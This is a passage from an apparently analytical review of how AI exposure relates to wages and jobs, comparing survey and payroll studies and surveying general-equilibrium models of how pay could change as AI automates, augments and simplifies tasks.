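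Much of that rise may come from a change in the survey. Until April 2024, the survey recorded anyone earning more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly $2,884. Since then, it has recorded the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners instead. Suppose a tenth of an occupation's workers earn more than the old limit and the top earners average $4,500. The occupation's average recorded pay would jump by about $160 a week, or $110 in 2010 prices, even if nobody got a raise. Highly paid occupations also tend to be the ones exposed to AI, and Chen and colleagues' chart shows pay rising sharply in 2024 and 2025, which fits this explanation.

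Vanguard, another investment firm, reached an even more positive conclusion. In roughly 140 occupations highly exposed to AI, real pay grew by 3.8 percent a year between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, compared with 0.7 percent in all others. Over the two years, pay in the exposed occupations grew about 6 percentage points more. The number of jobs in those occupations also grew faster, by 1.7 percent a year compared with 0.8 percent. Before the pandemic, real pay in the exposed group had grown more slowly than in the rest.

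Vanguard's mid-2023 starting date probably makes pay growth in the exposed jobs look stronger. Prices had risen faster than many salaries over the previous two years, so some of the later growth may be salaries catching up. If Vanguard's pay figures come from the household survey, as quarterly US figures by occupation usually do, the change in April 2024 would inflate them too.

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared wage growth since late 2022 with exposure to AI across 205 occupations and found almost no overall link. He then separated the occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers earn more than beginners. The median premium is 40 percent, but it is less than 10 percent for fast-food cooks and more than 100 percent for lawyers and insurance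 underwriters.

| Experience premium | Change in annual wage growth for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 points |
| 40 percent (the median) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| High (90th percentile of occupations) | +0.2 points |

Davis explains this with Autor and Thompson's model. Textbook knowledge is the expert part of a beginner's job but the routine part of an experienced worker's job, so the same software can replace beginners and help experienced workers. The estimates support his account, but they are small. Even in occupations where experience earns no extra pay, the estimated loss in pay totals less than 1 percent over three years for one standard deviation more exposure to AI.

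### The same people a year apart

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board compared each person's hourly pay with that person's pay a year earlier, which avoided much of the distortion in occupation averages. They used about 300,000 such pairs from the household survey, from 2012 to May 2026, and accounted for age, sex, education, industry and the number of vacancies per unemployed person in each occupation.

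Before 2023, pay grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. Since then, the advantage has roughly halved to about 0.4 points, though more exposed workers still get larger raises. The decline is 0.41 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

Workers exposed to AI who changed employers did at least as well as before, but fewer of them changed. Unemployment rose most in the most exposed group, which is about 4 percent of the labour force. It rose 1.4 percentage points there, compared with 0.4 in the two least exposed groups, mostly because unemployed people in the most exposed group took longer to find jobs. In early 2026, job-finding and job-switching began to recover among workers whose occupations were highly exposed and whose industries often asked for AI skills.

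The survey also asks people who have not changed employer whether their duties have changed. From about 2025, the share who said yes rose faster in the group most exposed to AI than in the other groups. AI may therefore be changing what these workers do before it visibly changes what they earn.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Pay measured | Comparison | Result for exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
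| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Real base pay on payrolls, to June 2026 | Fifths of occupations by exposure | Little difference |
| Azar and colleagues | Advertised pay, to June 2026 | Jobs in the same firm | −8.7% |
| Azar and colleagues | Median pay by occupation, 2025 | Occupations in the same industry | −4.9% |
| Edlich and Slok | Real pay by occupation, to 2025 | 11 occupations against the rest | −6.7 points |
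| Chen and colleagues | Weekly earnings, to August 2025 | More exposed half against a mix of the rest | +$89 a week |
| Vanguard | Real pay, 2023 to 2025 | About 140 occupations against the rest | +3.1 points a year |
| Davis | Wage growth by occupation since late 2022 | 205 occupations | No overall link |
| Ahn and Carollo | Hourly pay of the same people a year apart | More against less exposed workers | Lead over others halved |

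Some of these results are compatible. If employers offer new hires less and leave existing salaries alone, advertised pay falls quickly and average pay slowly. The three measures in the study by Azar and colleagues fit that pattern, with the largest falls in new positions and the smallest in the occupation as a whole. Small changes in annual raises are also easy to miss. If employers gave exposed staff raises one percentage point smaller each year, those workers' pay would be only about 3 percent behind after three years. That would be a real loss, though it would look small next to a 19 percent employment gap.

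The choice of exposure measure can reverse the result. Using Anthropic's data on Claude, Edlich and Slok selected 11 heavily exposed occupations, while Chen and colleagues selected half of all occupations. One study found lower pay and the other higher pay. Edlich and Slok also compared five exposure measures and found that they disagree more about occupations with higher average scores. This is a serious problem because those occupations matter most in these studies. A review by Brookings, a US think tank, notes that several clerical jobs score high on what AI could do but low on how much workers use it.

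Apollo's result and the 4.9 percent fall that Azar and colleagues found both rely on Labor Department pay data up to 2025, so anything unusual in those data would affect both.

Job advertisements that name AI skills give a misleading picture of typical pay. Smith reports a PwC estimate that employers pay 62 percent more for roles that ask for AI skills. Azar and colleagues compared workers in the same firm, occupation and city, and found a premium of 8 to 9 percent for listing such skills. Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the kinds of jobs that ask for AI skills, and neither is much evidence of how pay changes for an accountant who starts using AI at work.

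### What else changed around 2022

British data give the clearest reason to be careful about blaming AI for slow pay growth. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that pay had been growing more slowly in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the gap opened around 2019, three years before ChatGPT. According to Smith, the gap was widest among the better paid. The think tank suggests that weak productivity growth and a rising minimum wage could explain the gap. A higher minimum wage raises pay in low-paid jobs, few of which are exposed to AI, so pay in exposed jobs grows more slowly by comparison, even if nobody loses work to AI.

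There is no sign of damage to British employment either. TechRound reports that the Centre's review of 412 occupations found no meaningful difference between more and less exposed ones. In a later article for the Centre, *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio estimates that the most exposed occupations have grown by 5 to 10 percent since ChatGPT's release, while the least exposed have shrunk by 2 to 4 percent.

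In the US, Azar and colleagues found no steadily widening pay gap before 2022 between occupations more and less exposed to AI, so a trend that began in 2019 can't explain their result. But other causes of pay changes after 2022 could still be mistaken for an effect of AI. The industries they studied include cleaning and security firms, whose low-paid staff are among the least exposed. If pay for cleaners and guards rose quickly for other reasons, office workers' pay would fall behind by comparison.

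The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made businesses more cautious about hiring. According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the fall in young workers' employment stayed at 18 points, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms that had hired too many people in the pandemic.

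Remote work is another possible explanation for weaker junior hiring, because people can do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home, where new staff may be harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weaker junior hiring. However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires.

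Firms' own explanations for job cuts don't settle whether AI caused them. The Brookings review points out that it is easier for a chief executive to blame AI than to admit having hired too many people. Government policy also changed a lot. Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* mentions federal job cuts and immigration limits, and quotes Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab on how much is changing in the labour market at once.

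### Software developers and lawyers

Established developers' pay seems to have held up. Davis found that average weekly pay in computer systems design, which employs many of them, has risen 16.7 percent since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Employment in the industry fell 5 percent over the same period. Even if all the lost jobs had belonged to juniors on half the average pay, that would have raised the average by only about 2.6 percent. If firms also replaced juniors with senior staff, that could explain more of the rise.

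Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. Employers may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners before others, which would raise average pay among those who remained. Starting pay would also rise and hiring would fall if fewer young people wanted to become developers, but then the decline in hiring would be less worrying for the developers who are left.

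Advertised hourly pay in software development, IT and data jobs fell between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. Across all US jobs, advertised hourly pay rose by 1.7 percent and annual salaries by 2.9 percent. Indeed compared pay for the same job title in the same county, so the figures don't simply reflect a change in which jobs employers advertise. Beginners, interns and contractors are more likely to be paid hourly, so they may be losing ground while staff developers are not.

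Even the rise in salaried pay may not have kept up with prices. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that advertised pay overall rose 2.4 percent in the year to June 2026 and has grown more slowly than prices since mid-2025. Indeed's chief economist still expects fields exposed to AI, such as software, to add jobs and perhaps pay a "wage premium" (Burleigh 2026, in Fortune).

There is less evidence on lawyers. Experienced lawyers earn more than twice what beginners earn, so Davis's results suggest that AI exposure is more likely to raise pay in law than lower it. Advertised hourly pay in legal jobs rose over the year to early 2026, though by less than legal salaries. For the same difference in exposure, estimates by Azar and colleagues imply a fall in starting pay of roughly 4 percent in professional services, which include law firms, and 8 percent in the information industry. Paralegals and accountants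 also work in professional services, so the 4 percent may not apply to lawyers.

### How small an effect could these data show?

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one estimate from the household survey shows employment 4.5 percent lower for July 2025 to September 2026, with a standard error of 7.7. As a rule of thumb, a study has roughly a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant result when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. By that rule, the survey would reliably detect only effects of about 22 percent or more, so it can neither confirm nor rule out the 19 percent gap in ADP's records.

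Pay estimates are more precise. By the same rule, Ahn and Carollo could reliably detect a change in pay growth of about 0.6 points a year for a one standard deviation increase in exposure. They found a change of 0.4 points, so another sample of the same size could easily have missed it. Azar and colleagues could detect smaller effects with the employer survey they used, but their estimate ranges from 1.3 to 6.8 percent depending on the weights, which is far more variation than chance would produce.

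AI's effect on pay may still be small. US workers save about 2.2 percent of their hours with AI. For that saving and a price elasticity of demand (η) of 0.5, the pay formula gives a pay cut of 0.4 percent in an occupation that people can easily leave (ε of 2) and 1.6 percent in a closed profession (ε of 0.2). If AI saves 10 percent of the hours in a heavily exposed occupation, the cuts are about 2 and 7 percent. Pay takes years to adjust, so the cuts visible so far should be smaller.

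According to the formula, hours saved alone can't easily explain the largest estimates. For pay to fall by 8.7 percent, as advertised pay did, AI would have to save about 38 percent of the hours in an occupation with the average German supply elasticity of 2.1. Even if customers bought nothing extra when prices fell, it would have to save 17 percent. Employers may be offering less now because they expect to need fewer people later, and some may have gained bargaining power because exposed workers have fewer other jobs to go to. Part of the fall may also have nothing to do with AI.

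## What do economic models predict for pay as AI spreads?

Since 2022, AI has saved US workers only a few percent of their hours, so pay data from this period can't show what happens when it saves many more. To estimate that, economists build models of the whole labour market, choose how capable AI is, and calculate the resulting levels of pay and employment. One such model predicts a 28 percent rise in average pay, but adding one assumption reduces the predicted rise to 0.3 percent.

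### How a model turns tasks into pay

The models start from the tasks in each occupation and how much each task counts in the job. Researchers assume which tasks AI will do or speed up, then recalculate how much each kind of worker would produce in each occupation. In the model, workers move towards better pay, and prices fall where output grows, until customers buy everything that workers produce. Economists call this outcome a general equilibrium because prices, pay and job choices all adjust together.

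In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model three ways AI can change a task. Augmentation makes everyone faster at the task, automation has software do it instead, and simplification lowers the skill it requires, which helps less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones.

| Input to the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Tasks in 93 occupation groups | O*NET, the US task database |
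| Workers' skills, careers and pay | A US survey that has followed the same people since 1979 |
| Skill that each task requires | Language models' ratings |
| What AI can do to each task | Language models' ratings, for slow, moderate and rapid progress |
| Cost of automated work | 27 percent less than a person, from an earlier estimate |
| Elasticity of demand between occupations' products | 1.57, midway between two published estimates |
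| Unemployment | None, by assumption |

The data describe work before AI, and nearly everything about AI is a judgment. The main ratings come from Qwen 2.5, a language model released in 2024. Some checks of the ratings are reassuring. For example, on 200 ratings of the skills that economists' tasks require, the language models' scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of two human experts' scores. The estimates of the time AI saves are rougher. Most of the estimates for coding are about 30 percent, while results in experiments range from developers completing 65 percent more work to experienced developers being 19 percent slower.

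### Higher average pay and smaller gaps

In the moderate scenario, AI saves a quarter of the time on an average task and could do 22 percent of tasks on its own. Average pay ends up 27.6 percent higher than without AI. Augmentation alone would add 22 percent and automation 8 percent. Simplification lowers pay by 3 percent, because people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current skills, and AI leaves fewer of those.

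Simplification matters much more for the gap between high and low pay. In the model, someone whose skill is one step short of what a task requires, on a seven-step scale, is 4.3 percent less productive at it, and someone two steps short is 16 percent less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the person two steps short becomes 14 percent more productive, and a fully qualified person gains nothing.

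The next table shows the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th. The ratio starts at 2.96 in the model, below the 4.01 in the survey data.

| AI progress | Tasks AI could do on its own | Change in the ratio | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 14% | −13% | 2.6 |
| Moderate | 22% | −24% | 2.2 |
| Rapid | 37% | −33% | 2.0 |

These results assume that every worker uses AI and that starting to use it costs nothing. Althoff and Reichardt then add the cost of training people and reorganising work. They set these costs to match how many Americans used AI at work in 2024. The costs come to between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output and are highest for the slowest learners. With them included, average pay rises by only 0.3 percent, while the ratio of high to low pay still falls by 15 percent. Some people's pay must therefore fall. If pay at the 10th percentile rose by 9 percent,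 for example, pay at the 90th would fall by about 7 percent.

The 28 percent figure is not tied to a date. Economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect moderate AI progress to raise annual economic growth from 2.4 to 2.9 percent, which would add about 23 percent to output by 2050. The forecasts of AI experts imply a gain of 86 percent. Pay could grow more slowly than output if the owners of software and computers took a larger share. Althoff and Reichardt leave out those owners' income.

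### Gains and losses within one occupation

A single pay figure for an occupation can hide gains for some workers and losses for others. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a separate skill level for each of 38 kinds of task. They can't observe these skills, so they infer them from the jobs people chose and what those jobs paid. For example, if someone has worked both as a software engineer and as an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and the difference between that and their pay as an economist indicates how well they write.

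When software takes over a task, the worker's time moves to the remaining tasks in proportion to the time each already took. If a job consists of four tasks that take 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent of the time and software takes over the first, the other three grow to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Pay then depends on how good the worker is at those three tasks.

Suppose two lawyers each spend 40 percent of their time on documents and 60 percent with clients, so they have the same exposure score. The first is 50 percent better than average at documents, the second is 50 percent better than average with clients, and both are average at the other task. If software takes over the documents, the first lawyer's pay falls by 15 percent and the second's rises by 18 percent, before any change that affects all lawyers equally.

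Freund and Mann assume that software takes over the part of each task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. In their model, moderate exposure raises pay on average because software takes over things that people in the occupation weren't especially good at. High exposure lowers pay because people had often chosen the occupation for the skill that software now supplies. Secretaries and information clerks are among the most exposed. The return to social skills rises while that to analytical skills falls, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

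People who stay in highly exposed occupations see both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. The losers are "trapped" because AI also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would most naturally move to. Freund and Mann plot these workers' average losses on a scale that ends at about 22 percent, so losses of 10 or 20 percent look likely for some groups.

People who move into exposed occupations do well because AI now does the task that had kept them out. In an earlier version of the model, which held the price of each occupation's output fixed, Freund and Mann (2025) found that average pay rose in the most exposed occupations because different people now did the work. The people who had been in those occupations at the start lost pay on average, and those who left lost more than those who stayed.

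### More productive, but easier to enter

In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) build on Autor and Thompson's idea that expertise raises pay by limiting who can do a job. They asked language models to rate the expertise that 19,265 tasks require, with and without an AI assistant. From the ratings they calculated how much more productive AI would make each occupation and how many more people could do it. With AI, a nurse practitioner might make some diagnoses that used to need a doctor, and a paralegal might produce documents that used to need a lawyer.

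The two effects push pay in opposite directions, and which is stronger depends on the elasticity of demand, η. Suppose AI makes workers in an occupation 30 percent more productive and increases the number of qualified people by 30 percent, and all of them work in the occupation whatever it pays. Under the pay formula with newcomers, pay stays the same if η is 2 but falls by about 8 percent if η is 1.5.

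The ratings suggest that productivity gains grow with the expertise an occupation requires. The number of potential newcomers also grows at first, then drops sharply near the top, because few people are close to qualifying for the most demanding work. The model therefore predicts different things at different levels of pay:

- Low-paid occupations gain little productivity, but their pay rises as some workers leave for better jobs.
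- Upper-middle occupations become much more productive, and newcomers take away part of the gain.
- Pay at the very top rises sharply, because productivity grows and few newcomers arrive.

Overall, inequality between occupations increases. This contradicts Althoff and Reichardt's model, in which the best-paid workers gain almost nothing. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two models treat skill. In the first model, a person either qualifies for an occupation or doesn't, so slightly lower requirements for the top occupations let in hardly anyone. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, less skilled workers can do any job, but less well, and AI narrows the gap in every job.

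Hosseini and Lichtinger also built a version in which retraining time depends on both the old job and the new one, so a nurse can retrain more easily as a doctor than as a lawyer. In that version, easier entry alone reduces inequality between occupations by about 9 percent, and four-fifths of the change happens within nine years. Pay falls in the well-paid office occupations that attract newcomers.

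Some evidence suggests that AI is already lowering entry requirements. Althoff and Reichardt searched US job advertisements for specialist vocabulary, much as Autor and Thompson did with task descriptions. By early 2026, this vocabulary had become rarer in the occupations where their ratings predicted the most simplification, a trend that was absent before 2022. The wording may also have changed because employers now use AI to write advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job postings in 39 countries in which advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise required, but not where automation lowered it.

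### The largest predicted losses for skilled workers

Most of the figures for named skilled occupations come from Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario without adoption costs. The last column follows from the 27.6 percent rise in average pay.

| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Pay relative to the average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and similar health practitioners | +11% | +27% | about the same |
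| Business operations specialists, such as management analysts | −3% | no change | −22% |
| Architects and engineers; scientists | largest increases | falls | worse than −22% |

The predicted losses reach tens of percent, but they are relative to other workers' pay. If the change took until 2050, a management analyst's pay would fall behind by about 1 percent a year.

In the model, architecture, engineering and science gain the most workers and see the largest fall in average pay, because AI lets less skilled people do the work and these newcomers earn less. The fall in average pay therefore overstates how badly existing engineers do. An engineering degree becomes more valuable relative to other degrees, while degrees in law, philosophy and political science become less valuable.

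Between 2016 and 2024 the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all occupations. Their pay grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all occupations, so their relative pay fell by about 5 percent. Althoff and Reichardt consider this consistent with their model, in which AI attracts more people into the work. This is weak support for the model, because people without a medical licence can't legally read scans, however simple AI makes the task.

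Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, predict smaller differences. Real pay rises in every occupation, but least for scientific technicians and administrative workers. Total real income grows by 8.7 percent, but about half of that comes from more people working and from longer hours.

### Why the predictions differ

The models use high elasticities of demand (η), 2 in Freund and Mann and 1.57 in Althoff and Reichardt. In the one-occupation pay formula, automation raises pay when η is above 1 and nobody new can enter. Pay losses in these models therefore come mainly from new entrants, lost specialities and work that passes to machines. Losses would be larger in an occupation whose customers buy little more when the price falls, such as one with an η of 0.5.

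Carpena and Galle show how demand interacts with how easily people can move. When AI lowers the cost of one occupation's output relative to another's, the first occupation's relative pay changes in proportion to

(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)

Here σ measures how easily machines replace people within the occupation, ψ how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and κ how easily workers move. Relative pay falls only if σ is larger than ψ. Suppose σ is 3, ψ is 1.5 and costs fall by 20 percent. Workers' relative pay then falls by about 11 percent if they can't usefully move (κ of 1), and by about 5 percent if κ is 5.

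Most of the models probably make it too easy for workers to change occupations. In the earlier version of Freund and Mann's model, only 18 percent of workers stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the data. The newer version still has too much switching, which makes leaving a declining occupation look easier than it is. Althoff and Reichardt's model includes a switching cost equal to 29 percent of a year's pay, and its workers stay in their occupations about as often as real ones. *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) also models how switching affects people already in the occupation that workers move into.

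All three main models also assume that everyone who wants a job has one and that pay adjusts fully. Workers in these models earn exactly what they add to output, so there are no rents for an employer to bargain away. In practice, salaries fall slowly, so employers would at first leave vacancies unfilled and dismiss workers in place of some of the predicted pay cuts. Carpena and Galle allow for unemployment, and in their model AI reduces it.

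Predictions also depend on the time frame. Mouton (2025), in *Partial Job Automation*, predicts that pay inequality and job losses appear in the short run and ease as the machines get cheaper. Most of the other results describe an economy that has finished adjusting, and that adjustment could take longer than the rest of an older worker's career.

### When AI does nearly all of a job

Even the rapid-progress scenario leaves 63 percent of tasks to people. We can estimate the effect of further automation by using Althoff and Reichardt's assumptions that software costs 27 percent less than a person and that η is 1.57, and by ignoring any other help from AI.

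| Share of work software does | Cost of software compared with a person | Hours still wanted at the old pay |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 27% less | −14% |
| 90% | 27% less | −85% |
| 90% | 90% less | +36% |

With 90 percent automation and modest savings, the product gets only about a quarter cheaper, so most of the occupation has to find other work. If software costs a tenth as much as people, the price falls enough that the occupation needs more hours than before. But customers would then have to buy nearly 14 times as much, and few products have kept a demand elasticity of 1.57 over such a range; cloth did not.

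When software can do every task in a job, workers have no remaining tasks to concentrate on. Althoff and Reichardt rate all 12 of a telemarketer's tasks as automatable. In their model, employment in the wider group of sales workers falls sharply while relative pay holds steady, because the people who leave find work elsewhere. They can do so if a few occupations are nearly automated and the others are not. If most office occupations became nearly automated at the same time, everyone would still have a job in the models, but people would be competing for the few tasks that software can't do.

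By late 2026, several of the models' assumptions about AI looked out of date. Freund and Mann use ratings from 2023. In June 2026, Althoff and Reichardt considered their slow scenario, in which AI can do 14 percent of work on its own, the closest to current abilities. The latest coding tools submit complete changes for a colleague to review, so the share is probably well above 14 percent, at least in software.

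Better software also undermines simplification, the force that raises low pay most in Althoff and Reichardt's results. The evidence that weaker workers gain most comes largely from experiments where people did the task with an AI assistant. Once software does the whole task, it can no longer help a beginner do it better. The remaining work is checking the result, which often takes an expert.

The adoption costs come from 2024. Many more people use AI at work now, so the costs have probably fallen or the benefits grown. If the rest of the model is right, the true gain in average pay should then be between 0.3 and 28 percent.

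In the moderate scenario, total pay in building maintenance and in construction rises by about 50 percent, largely because the ratings cover generative AI but not robots that could clean a building or wire a house.
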